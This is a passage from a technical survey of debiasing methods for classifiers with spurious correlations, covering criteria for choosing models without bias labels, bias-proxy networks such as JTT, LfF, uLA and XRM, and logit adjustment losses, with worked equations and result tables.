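$$\mathrm{Acc}_1 = \mathrm{Acc}_2 = (1-\pi)\,a + \pi\,c = \text{average accuracy}$$

Worst-class and class-balanced accuracy are now the same as average accuracy. In the earlier example of models A and B, using either one therefore leads to the same mistake of choosing A.

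The class difference is zero for both models, so it can't separate them. In a real validation set with 500 images per class, chance would typically produce a difference of about a point, so the choice between A and B would be mostly luck. Li and colleagues, who call the class difference ClassDiff, observed that a smaller value went with higher worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets and in every controlled setting they tried, but only "as long as ClassDiff does not fluctuate around the same value". The symmetric case fails that condition because the class difference only fluctuates around zero.

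This example differs from CelebA in how the models do on the larger group in each class. On CelebA, model D improved on both blond women and blond men. Here, model B gains on bias-conflicting images but loses on the bias-aligned images of the same class, and at $\pi = 5\%$ the loss outweighs the gain.

Class-balanced accuracy equals overall accuracy whenever all classes have the same number of validation examples, with or without symmetric bias. In the benchmark, the two criteria have identical shortfalls on ImageNetBG and Living17, whose classes are equal in size, and on MultiNLI, whose classes are almost equal. On MetaShift, whose two classes, cats and dogs, are similar in size, worst-class accuracy gains only 0.4 points over overall accuracy. Overall accuracy already does well there, perhaps because even the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training set.

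Unequal class sizes don't break the symmetry if $\pi$, $a$ and $c$ are the same in both classes, because the equation then holds however rare one class is. The proportions are symmetric in CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays from two sources, where 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one source and 90% of the healthy cases from the other. Fewer than 2% of the images show pneumonia, yet choosing by worst-class accuracy gains only 1.3 points over choosing by overall accuracy. The symmetric proportions may partly explain this small gain, although the model's accuracies need not be symmetric.

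Exact symmetry is unlikely in natural data, because some classes are harder to recognise than others, but benchmarks are often designed to have it. In Colored MNIST, every digit is tied to its colour equally strongly, so class labels are little help in identifying which model relies on colour. Worst-class accuracy may then be highest for the model that is best at the hardest digit.

### Losses of two points and of twenty

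Yang and colleagues report that selecting models without bias labels lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points, averaged over all methods. They contrast this with losses of over 20 points reported elsewhere. The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

The selection criterion explains much of the gap. The large losses came from selecting by average accuracy, and the benchmark shows losses of that size under the same criterion, 18.6 points on CelebA and 30.9 on CheXpert, even though the criterion chose only the stopping point. The datasets also differ, since Idrissi and colleagues used four on which the choice of criterion matters, while the benchmark also includes datasets such as ImageNetBG, where no sensible criterion loses much.

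The mean loss across methods is below two points, but JTT lost 21.7 points on CelebA in the same benchmark when models were chosen by worst-class accuracy, which requires no bias labels. The low mean therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss for a method whose settings determine whether it removes any bias.

Li and colleagues obtained much smaller losses for JTT with the class difference. They also tested their own method, BAM, which adds a trainable correction to the logits of each training example. These corrections absorb the labels of hard examples, so the network itself learns mainly the easy ones. Training then continues without the corrections and with the network's mistakes upweighted. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under each criterion, averaged over three runs:

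| Method and criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, worst-group accuracy | 89.2% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| BAM, class difference | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |
| JTT, worst-group accuracy | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| JTT, class difference | 87.1% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 77.7% |

The largest loss is 3.4 points, again on CelebA, where the standard deviation across runs also rises from about one point to more than three. However, Li and colleagues took general settings such as the learning rate and regularisation strength from earlier work on JTT, without an extensive search. Liu and colleagues had tuned JTT with bias labels. Li and colleagues therefore used the class difference to choose among candidates that were probably already good, whereas the settings in the benchmark were drawn at random from wide ranges.

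### Selection in two methods from 2025

In recent work, Ye and colleagues select models by worst-class accuracy for comparisons without bias labels. They also tested average and worst-group accuracy as criteria. Their method, Evidential Alignment, retrains the last layer of an ordinary network in two stages. The first trains the network to estimate its own uncertainty, and the second weights misclassified examples by that estimate. Both stages train on half of the validation set, and the other half is reserved for selection. Ye and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

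The Waterbirds figure benefits from the balanced backgrounds in the validation set. Because the second stage samples both classes equally often, all four groups appear equally often in training, even without bias labels. Results from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. Without bias labels, DFR reached 89.0% on Waterbirds using validation data, while a similar method that refits the last layer on class-balanced training data reached 76.3%. CelebA is a better test because blond men remain rare in its validation set.

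Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, use a different criterion. Their method also retrains the last layer, after switching off neurons that seem to carry the bias. For each neuron $i$ and class $y$, it computes

$$\delta_i^y = \mathrm{median}(\text{activation on misclassified examples}) - \mathrm{median}(\text{activation on correctly classified examples})$$

A positive value means that the neuron is typically more active when the network misclassifies examples of class $y$, and the method sets such neurons to zero. To select a model, Zheng and colleagues compute a spuriousness fitness score, the sum of $|\delta_i^y|$ over all neurons and classes, and choose the model with the highest score. The score requires only class labels and the network's activations, and their case for using it to select models is mainly empirical.

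They also ran NeuronTune with worst-class accuracy as the criterion, alongside JTT and AFR, a method that retrains the last layer with weights based on each example's loss. The usual criterion in this table is worst-group accuracy for JTT and AFR, and the fitness score for NeuronTune:

| Method | Waterbirds, usual criterion | Waterbirds, worst-class | CelebA, usual criterion | CelebA, worst-class |
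|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 84.2% | 81.1% | 52.3% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 91.8% | 83.1% | 83.0% |

On CelebA, NeuronTune has the same average result with worst-class accuracy as with the fitness score, but its standard deviation is 2.8 points with the former and 1.1 with the latter. With worst-class accuracy, JTT loses almost 29 points and AFR loses 13. JTT's figures under its usual criterion match those in the original paper, so differences in training may account for part of its loss. Even so, JTT's 52.3% with worst-class accuracy is close to the 48.3% that Yang and colleagues obtained with the same criterion. Choosing by worst-class accuracy can therefore miss good settings for JTT even on CelebA, where the hard group belongs to the rare class.

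## Guessing the bias from a second network

Class labels help little in choosing a model when the bias is equally strong in every class, so a fair comparison then needs a substitute for the missing bias attribute. This is usually the predictions of a second network, called a *bias proxy*.

The proxy trains on the same class labels as the main network, without bias labels, but under a restriction meant to keep it from learning more than the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, the ideal proxy would classify every bird on water as a waterbird and every bird on land as a landbird. Its predictions would always match the background, so it would misclassify exactly the bias-conflicting images, such as a waterbird on land.

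Let $\hat b(x)$ be the class that the proxy predicts. Tsirigotis and colleagues form a *pseudo-group* from each pair $(y, \hat b(x))$, giving up to $K^2$ pseudo-groups for $K$ classes. Pezeshki and colleagues record only whether $\hat b(x)$ equals $y$, which gives $2K$. With two classes, both schemes produce the same four pseudo-groups. With the ten digits of Colored MNIST, the first scheme produces 100 and the second 20, and the second groups 3s that have the zeros' colour with 3s that have the sevens' colour.

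### Why a restricted network finds the bias

All of these methods assume that the network learns the spurious feature earlier, or more easily, than the intended one. Nam and colleagues tested this by swapping the two features. They trained one network to recognise digits when colour was the bias attribute, and another to recognise colours when the digit was. In both cases, 99% of the training images followed the correlation. The table gives accuracy on test data without the correlation:

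| Dataset | Feature to recognise | Bias attribute | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The same correlation between two attributes does great harm when a network is trained to predict one of them and almost none when it is trained to predict the other. Nam and colleagues call the harmful kind of bias malignant and the harmless kind benign.

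A small linear model shows where the order comes from. Let the label be $y = \pm 1$. The intended feature always equals $v\,y$. The bias feature equals $u\,y$ on bias-aligned examples and $-u\,y$ on bias-conflicting ones, which make up a share $\pi$ of the data. Training starts with both weights at zero and uses the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. After one gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$, the weights are

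$$w_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\alpha}{2}(1-2\pi)\,u, \qquad w_{\text{intended}} = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,v$$

and the score in favour of the correct class on a bias-conflicting example is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(v^2 - (1-2\pi)\,u^2\right)$$

This is negative whenever $(1-2\pi)\,u^2 > v^2$, and the model then misclassifies every bias-conflicting example. The bias feature has to be only about 5% larger than the intended one at $\pi = 5\%$, and 41% larger at $\pi = 25\%$. With enough further training, the model classifies everything correctly because the intended feature fits every label, so the useful mistakes exist only for a limited time.

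Nam and colleagues saw the same sequence in real networks. Under malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and only later began to fall. Under benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable, so a proxy's mistakes would carry no information about the bias.

Other work supports the idea that networks tend to rely on simple features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined an MNIST digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, yet the trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Neither larger networks nor stronger regularisation changed this.

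But the preference can change with the strength of the misleading feature and with the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports experiments with digits that carried a misleading pixel. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent favoured the digit when the pixel was faint and the pixel when it was bright, which matches the role of $u$ in the linear model. Muon, a newer optimiser, learned both features at the same time, so an early-stopped proxy trained with it would have less to detect.

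The amount of data matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a network learns the rule that minimises the total bits needed to describe the rule and the labels given the rule. On Waterbirds, a background rule with 5% exceptions leaves about 0.29 bits to describe per label, or about 1,370 bits for the whole training set. On this account, the network learns a perfect rule based on the bird only if that rule takes less than 1,370 bits more to describe than the background rule. With ten times as many images, this limit is ten times as large, so a restriction that suits a small dataset may be too loose for a large one.

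### Stopping early

The simplest restriction is a short training run. JTT stops its first network after $T$ epochs, and the output is that network's error set. Liu and colleagues used the true groups to examine this set on Waterbirds. They found that it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but that these were only 19.1% of the set. Their figures for the other groups imply a set of roughly 257 images:

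| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 68 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 0.1% |

More than half of the error set is bias-aligned, and the set leaves out most of the landbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is due to class sizes, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. An early network makes more mistakes on the rarer class whatever the background. On CelebA, blond women seem to make up about three quarters of the error set for the same reason.

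These bias-aligned images still help JTT. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, the final network's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each image in the set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86%. JTT's good results are therefore weak evidence that its first network recovers the background. Some of the benefit comes from giving more weight to the rarer class.

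The method breaks down if $T$ is wrong, and Liu and colleagues needed bias labels to set it. Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang (2021), in *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, avoid needing these labels by always stopping after one epoch. They choose the proxy's other settings by its average accuracy on the validation set. Average accuracy favours models that exploit the bias, which is useful in a proxy, though not in a final model. The output is again an error set, and they train several such proxies to obtain pseudo-groups for validation. JTT's error sets, tuned with bias labels, could have higher recall than theirs but had similar precision.

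However, how much a network learns in one epoch depends on the size of the dataset. An epoch on CelebA covers 34 times as many images as an epoch on Waterbirds, so stopping after one epoch may be too early for one proxy and too late for another. The rule works best when the bias is very easy to learn. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses a one-epoch proxy on Biased MNIST, a set of digits with a colour bias, and reports that the proxy's predictions closely matched the true colours.

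### Generalised cross-entropy

Learning from Failure (LfF) changes the proxy's loss instead of its training time. If $p_y$ is the probability that the proxy assigns to the correct class, the generalised cross-entropy is

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy $-\log p_y$. At $q = 1$ it is simply $1 - p_y$. Differentiating with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ shows what the change does:

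$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{GCE} = -p_y^{\,q-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, p_y = p_y^{\,q} \cdot \nabla_\theta(-\log p_y)$$

Each example's ordinary gradient is multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$, which is close to one if the network already gets the example right and close to zero if it is confidently wrong. For ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit has size $1 - p_y$. The next table compares the two losses for $q = 0.7$:

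| Probability of the correct class | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, generalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Under ordinary cross-entropy, the examples with the worst predictions have the most influence. Under the generalised loss, influence peaks at $p_y = q/(1+q)$, here about 0.41, and declines as $p_y$ falls below that. Once the proxy begins to rely on colour, the digits in unusual colours therefore affect it less and less, and it relies on colour even more.

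LfF trains this proxy alongside the main network. The output is a weight for each training example rather than a set of mistakes:

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_{\text{proxy}}}{\ell_{\text{proxy}} + \ell_{\text{main}}}$$

Both terms are ordinary cross-entropy losses on that example. If the proxy's loss is 4 and the main network's is 1, the weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.01 and 0.1, the weight is 0.09.

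Nam and colleagues also trained the proxy with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the generalised loss. Accuracy on unbiased Colored MNIST was then 49.9%, no better than without debiasing, compared with 74.0% for the full method. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it was 25.2%, compared with 41.4% for the full method. The difference arose because the proxy reached about 50% accuracy on bias-conflicting digits during training with ordinary cross-entropy, but stayed close to random guessing with the generalised loss.

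The factor $p_y^{\,q}$ depends only on the proxy's confidence, so it also reduces the influence of bias-aligned images that are hard for other reasons, such as a badly written digit in its usual colour. The loss delays memorisation but doesn't rule it out, because the gradients on bias-conflicting examples are small but not zero. Their size depends on $q$, which the user has to choose.

### A linear classifier on frozen features

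Tsirigotis and colleagues restrict what the proxy can adjust. Their method, uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment), builds it in three steps:

1. Train an image network on the training images without any labels. This is self-supervised learning. The algorithm they use, MoCoV2+, makes two random alterations of each image and trains the network to give them similar features, and to give different images dissimilar ones.
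2. Freeze this network, so that its features no longer change.
3. Train a linear classifier on the frozen features to predict the class labels, using ordinary cross-entropy.

The proxy takes an image and outputs a probability for each class. A linear classifier has few trainable weights. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, with 512 features and ten classes, it has about 5,000 for 50,000 images, so it cannot easily fit each exception individually.

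To find out what the frozen features contain, Tsirigotis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on them for two tasks. One predicted the class, as the proxy does. The other, a separate classifier trained on the true bias labels, predicted the bias attribute. The table gives their accuracy on held-out data with the training distribution and on data with balanced groups, followed by the difference in points:

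| Dataset | Class, training distribution | Class, balanced | Fall | Bias attribute, training distribution | Bias attribute, balanced | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (1% bias-conflicting) | 98.86% | 27.01% | 71.9 | 99.88% | 96.04% | 3.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (1%) | 98.93% | 36.53% | 62.4 | 99.60% | 82.05% | 17.6 |
| sMPI3D (three colours per shape) | 98.19% | 66.08% | 32.1 | 99.91% | 87.22% | 12.7 |
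| CelebA | 94.01% | 75.44% | 18.6 | 95.74% | 90.60% | 5.1 |

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the class predictor loses 62 points when the correlation disappears, while the bias predictor loses less than 18. The corruption is therefore much easier to predict from the features than the object is, and a classifier trained on class labels relies heavily on the corruption.

The 82.05%, however, comes from a classifier that had the true bias labels, so it doesn't measure how accurately the proxy guesses the bias. The class column is more informative about the proxy. In the balanced data, one image in ten is bias-aligned, so a classifier that used only the corruption would score about 10% on the objects. The actual score was 36.53%, so the classifier must have recognised the objects in at least 29% of the bias-conflicting images. A proxy with this accuracy would fail to mark those images as bias-conflicting.

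The self-supervised step can also remove the bias attribute from the network's features. If the random alterations changed an image's colours, the network would learn to ignore colour, and no proxy built on its features could detect a colour bias. For Colored MNIST, Tsirigotis and colleagues used only cropping and blurring. They checked that the features still contained the bias attribute by using the bias classifiers above, which a user without bias labels could not do.

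For Waterbirds, they replaced their own self-supervised pretraining with a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to match earlier work. They trained the linear classifier on it for only 50 steps of 64 images, which is less than one epoch and the shortest of the seven durations they tried. The network produces 2,048 features per image and there are only 4,795 training images, so even a linear classifier could probably fit most of the exceptions if training continued. So on Waterbirds, uLA's proxy seems to depend on early stopping as well.

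*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) goes further and makes the intended feature harder to use. It starts from the frozen features of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. It removes the directions in feature space that represent the classes and trains a linear proxy on what remains. The proxy then has to rely more on features such as the background, and its mistakes define the pseudo-groups. This requires the class directions to be separate from the bias, because removing directions that overlap with it also removes part of what the proxy should detect.

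### Memorisation

All these restrictions guard against a proxy that fits every training label. Such a proxy has $\hat b(x) = y$ for every training example, so all pseudo-groups with $\hat b(x) \neq y$ are empty and the remaining ones are the classes. It no longer marks any training example as bias-conflicting, however strongly it relied on the bias at first. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can happen within very few epochs.

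A network that fits every training image still makes mistakes on new ones. But the ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained this way on Waterbirds was right on 60% of the test images in its worst group. If its mistakes were used to mark bias-conflicting examples in new data, most of that group would be left unmarked. A good proxy therefore has to be wrong on nearly all bias-conflicting examples, including those it was trained on.

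### XRM's twin networks

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, addresses both problems. It judges each training example by a network that has not trained on it, and it changes the training labels so that the networks become more biased. The input is a training set with class labels, and the output is a yes-or-no mark for every training and validation example. The steps are as follows:

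1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, the twins. Each twin trains on its own half and holds out the other.
2. At each iteration, update each twin on its own half using a cross-entropy that gives all classes equal weight.
3. Let the twin that has held an example out predict its class. If $p$ is the probability it assigns to its predicted class, replace the example's current label by that prediction with probability

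$$P(\text{replace}) = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

4. Repeat until training converges.

With two classes, the probability of replacement is zero at $p = 0.5$, 80% at $p = 0.9$ and 100% at $p = 1$. Subtracting $1/K$ keeps labels from changing at the start of training, when predictions are random guesses. Replacement has no effect if the prediction matches the current label.

Suppose one twin predicts "landbird" with a probability of 0.9 for a held-out image of a waterbird on land. The label will probably change to "landbird", and the other twin will then train on the image as one more landbird on land instead of memorising it as an exception. This makes the other twin's predictions for the first twin's half more biased in turn. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

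After training, a *cross-mistake* rule marks an example as soon as either twin disagrees with its original label:

$$e(x,y) = 1 \quad \text{if } \hat y_a(x) \neq y \text{ or } \hat y_b(x) \neq y, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$ are the twins' predictions. Each training example was held out from at least one twin, and neither twin has trained on the validation examples, so the same rule works for both sets. The rule must use the original labels. The paper's short program overwrites the training labels and then applies the rule to the new ones, so anyone who copies it should save the originals first.

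The twins have their own settings, such as learning rate and weight decay. Pezeshki and colleagues train them with ten random combinations and keep the one that leaves the most labels different from the originals at the last iteration. Each changed label is a confident mistake on held-out data, so a high count suggests that the twins rely strongly on the bias. The researchers discard the rare combinations in which the twins misclassify every example of a class, since these would also produce a high count. This selection uses no bias labels. On Waterbirds, the count correlated strongly with the worst-group accuracy of models later trained on the resulting groups.

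Pezeshki and colleagues tested how much the twins rely on the bias, using images that placed an MNIST digit above an item of clothing. The clothing always matched the label, and the digit matched it 99% of the time. They then erased the digit and compared the logits. An ordinary network had relied mainly on the digit and partly on the clothing. The twins had relied almost entirely on the digit, as a proxy for the bias should.

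XRM also combines several restrictions. In the main image benchmarks, the twins are linear layers on a frozen, pretrained network, much like uLA's proxy. Pezeshki and colleagues report that both the held-out halves and the label changes are essential. Training takes about ten minutes on Waterbirds, compared with 20 hours for Bao and Barzilay's learning to split.

The marks can be informative even when nobody has defined a bias. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the twins correctly classified planes in blue skies and deer on green landscapes, while many of the planes and deer they misclassified had other backgrounds.

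XRM has trouble with mislabelled data. CrossSplit, an earlier method for datasets with wrong labels, also trains two networks on separate halves, but it treats a confident held-out mistake as a sign of a wrong label. The twins can predict "landbird" both for a real waterbird on land and for a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird. XRM may then put both in one pseudo-group, and later training would emphasise the wrong label. XRM also fails if the intended feature is easier to learn than the bias, since the twins then learn that feature instead.

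### Training the proxy on generated images

Ciranni and colleagues prevent memorisation by training the proxy only on generated images. They train a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to produce images of a given class. If 95% of the waterbirds in the data are on water, most generated waterbirds will be too. They generate 1,000 images per class, train the proxy on them and apply it to the real training set. The simplest version of the method marks every real image that the proxy misclassifies. Another version marks only the misclassified images whose loss is far above average, which helped when bias-conflicting images were very rare.

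They report that the proxy distinguished bias-aligned from bias-conflicting training images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ, a set of portraits in which age is the class and gender the bias attribute. If these are plain accuracies over all training images, they are weak, because a rule that labelled every image bias-aligned would score 95% on Waterbirds and 99.5% on BFFHQ. Precision and recall on the bias-conflicting images would be more informative. Stronger evidence for the proxy is that Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.3% on Waterbirds when it used the proxy's plain mistakes as groups.

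The approach is slow, since training the diffusion model on the 19,200 BFFHQ images takes about 14 hours, and image quality may suffer if the dataset is very small. The results also depend on the generator's sampling settings. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that the same diffusion model can amplify or reduce a bias depending on the number of sampling steps. With the wrong setting, the generated images could contain many more exceptions to the bias, and the proxy would learn the intended feature from them.

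### Blurring images after training

In August 2026, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposed a way to find the rare examples in a network that has already fitted the training data. The idea is that the network classifies bias-aligned examples by a shared rule but fits each bias-conflicting example individually, which makes those predictions fragile. Kumar blurs every training image and marks those whose predicted class changes:

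$$s(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } \hat y(\text{blur}(x)) \neq \hat y(x), \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The class and this mark together define the pseudo-groups. The method doesn't require choosing a stopping time and needs only two predictions per image from an existing network.

On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 69.6% of waterbirds on land and 70.7% of landbirds on water, but for only 3.5% of waterbirds on water and 7.3% of landbirds on land. Because the bias-aligned groups are much larger, only 169 of the 462 marked images were bias-conflicting, which gives a precision of 36.6%. Recall was 70.4%. By comparison, the counts for JTT's error set imply a precision of about 46% and a recall of about 49%.

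Kumar then trained a new network, drawing equally often from each pseudo-group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% with ordinary training to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when balancing used the true groups. The many false marks did limited damage because marked waterbirds formed a small pseudo-group, and about half of them were actually waterbirds on land. Balanced sampling therefore raised the share of waterbirds on land in the training draws from 1.2% to about 13%, compared with 25% if the true groups were used.

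The evidence comes from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other blur strengths. Blurring removes fine detail, such as the shape of a beak, but preserves the broad colours of the background, so a prediction may change because the bird has become unrecognisable and only the background is left, rather than because the network memorised the image. In that case the method would work only for biases that survive blurring. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where some corruptions are fine noise, blurring could erase the bias instead.

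### Explanations and difficulty scores

Some recent methods use the network's internals rather than its mistakes. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes ExMap, which makes a heatmap of the image regions behind each prediction and clusters the heatmaps into pseudo-groups. This assumes that predictions based on the bias attribute have visibly different heatmaps from those based on the intended feature. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses gradients to identify biased concepts in a trained network and corrects its predictions without retraining. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, which is still well below the accuracy of methods that retrain the network.

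In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) find that common scores for choosing informative training examples depend largely on the spurious feature, so they are a poor measure of how hard the intended feature is to recognise. Their method scores the difficulty of the two features separately instead of using a single measure.

Better explanations may not produce better groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, another method that groups examples by explanations of the network's predictions. In the worst case, only 20% of the examples it assigned to a minority group had the correct bias label.

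## Logit adjustment losses

JTT and LfF use a guess at the bias attribute to give some examples more weight, while logit adjustment uses it to change the logits. During training, logit adjustment adds to each class's logit the log of that class's frequency given the bias attribute. It leaves this term out at prediction. Because the added term already accounts for the spurious correlation, the network can lower its loss further only by learning something else about the image.

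### Starting from unequal class sizes

The loss comes from work on class imbalance, where some classes are rare and there is no bias attribute. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, set out to maximise class-balanced accuracy. An ordinary classifier estimates

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

and so favours common classes through the factor $p(y)$. If all classes were equally common, that factor would be the same for each of them, and the best prediction would be the class with the highest $p(x \mid y)$. To reach that prediction from skewed data, Menon and colleagues add the log-prior to the logits inside the cross-entropy:

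$$\ell(y, f(x)) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x) + \log p(y)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x) + \log p(k)}}$$

Training fits the sum $f_y(x) + \log p(y)$ to $\log p(y \mid x)$, up to a constant that is the same for every class. The network's own logits are then

$$f_y(x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + \text{const} = \log p(x \mid y) + \text{const}$$

and the highest of them identifies the class that maximises $p(x \mid y)$.

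Menon and colleagues tested the adjusted loss on two round clouds of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with only 5% of the points from the first cloud. If the clouds have unit variance, the log-ratio of their densities is $2(x_1 + x_2)$. An ordinary classifier predicts the rare class only when the log-ratio exceeds log 19, or 2.94, which places the boundary close to the rare cloud's centre. It misclassifies about 35% of the rare class and 0.7% of the common one. If the classifier ignores how common each class is, the boundary runs through the origin and both error rates are 7.9%, which is optimal when the two classes count equally. In the experiment, the classifier trained with the adjusted loss came close to this optimum.

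Subtracting $\log p(y)$ from the logits of an ordinary classifier makes the same correction after training. The two methods give the same solution when the training problem is convex, but a neural network may reach a different one. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as its rarest, class-balanced error was 27.2% with ordinary training, 22.6% with the correction after training and 22.3% with the adjusted loss. On iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs, the corresponding errors were 38.7%, 34.0% and 33.6%. Using both corrections would be a mistake because it would remove the prior twice.

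### Conditioning on the bias attribute

Class frequencies alone do not describe a spurious correlation. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in the Waterbirds training set, so adjusting by $\log p(y)$ shifts predictions towards "waterbird" on every background. This improves accuracy for waterbirds on land but reduces it for landbirds on water, which an ordinary network already tends to misclassify as waterbirds.

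Tsirigotis and colleagues therefore replace $p(y)$ with $p(y \mid z)$, the frequency of the class among examples with the same bias attribute. With true bias labels, the model that they train is

$$p_f(y \mid x, z) \propto \exp\big(f_y(x) + \log p_{\text{data}}(y \mid z)\big)$$

Bayes' rule, applied separately for each value of $z$, shows what the ideal network learns:

$$p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x, z) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x \mid y, z)\; p_{\text{data}}(y \mid z)}{p_{\text{data}}(x \mid z)}$$

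If the model fits this probability exactly, taking logarithms and cancelling $\log p_{\text{data}}(y \mid z)$ on both sides gives

$$f_y(x) = \log p_{\text{data}}(x \mid y, z) + \text{const}$$

The denominator does not depend on the class, so it is part of the constant. If all groups are equally common in the test data, each class is equally common on a given background, so the class with the highest $f_y(x)$ is also the most probable.

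The network receives only $x$, but the right-hand side also contains $z$. This is not a problem if the input reveals the attribute, as a photograph usually reveals its background. Otherwise the derivation needs another assumption. Tsirigotis and colleagues assume that the ratio $p(x \mid y, z)/p(x \mid z)$ is the same for every $z$.

Logit correction (LC), an earlier method, adds the logarithm of the joint frequency instead. It comes from the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues whose cross-entropy formula appears above, not from the group of the same name behind JTT. Writing $a$ for the bias attribute, as they do,

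$$\log p(y, a) = \log p(y \mid a) + \log p(a)$$

The last term is the same for every class, and adding a constant to all logits leaves the softmax unchanged. The two offsets therefore give the same loss and gradients when they use the same frequencies.

The conditional form is also defined for combinations of class and attribute that never occur in training. If $p(y \mid z)$ is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and the model gives that class a probability of zero for that attribute, so training neither raises nor lowers the class's logit on those examples. Reweighting by the inverse group frequency would have to divide by zero. However, a defined loss doesn't ensure that the network will recognise the missing combinations, because it has to do so from features it learned on other groups.

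### A worked example

Suppose that 95% of the birds photographed on water are waterbirds, and that a network gives both classes a logit of zero for every such image. Ordinary cross-entropy would assign each bird a loss of 0.69. With logit adjustment, the logits become log 0.95 = −0.05 for "waterbird" and log 0.05 = −3.00 for "landbird", and the softmax turns these back into 95% and 5%:

| Bird on water | Probability of correct class | Loss | Size of gradient |
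|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| Waterbird | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

*Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) makes the same comparison for rare and common classes. At equal logits, an example from a rare class has a larger gradient with respect to the correct class's logit than one from a common class.

These gradients don't push the network to use the background, because they cancel when added up. Among 100 birds on water, 95 waterbirds each push the "waterbird" logit up by 0.05 and five landbirds each push it down by 0.95, so both totals are 4.75. A feature that is present in all these images and indicates only water therefore receives no net gradient. Under ordinary cross-entropy, each bird pushes by 0.5, which leaves a net push of 45 towards "waterbird".

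The adjustment also acts as a margin. For a landbird on water, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,f_{\text{water}} - f_{\text{land}} + \log(0.95/0.05)}\right)$$

where $f_{\text{water}}$ and $f_{\text{land}}$ are the logits for the two kinds of bird. The landbird logit has to lead by log 19 = 2.94 before the loss falls to 0.69, the value that ordinary training assigns to a tie. For a waterbird on water the sign reverses, and the correct logit can trail by 2.94 for the same loss.

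Multiplying the log-prior by an adjustment strength $\eta$ multiplies this margin:

| $\eta$ | Margin | Loss, landbird | Loss, waterbird | Net push towards "waterbird" per 100 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 45.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.68 | 0.21 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.89 | 5.89 | 0.003 | −4.7 |

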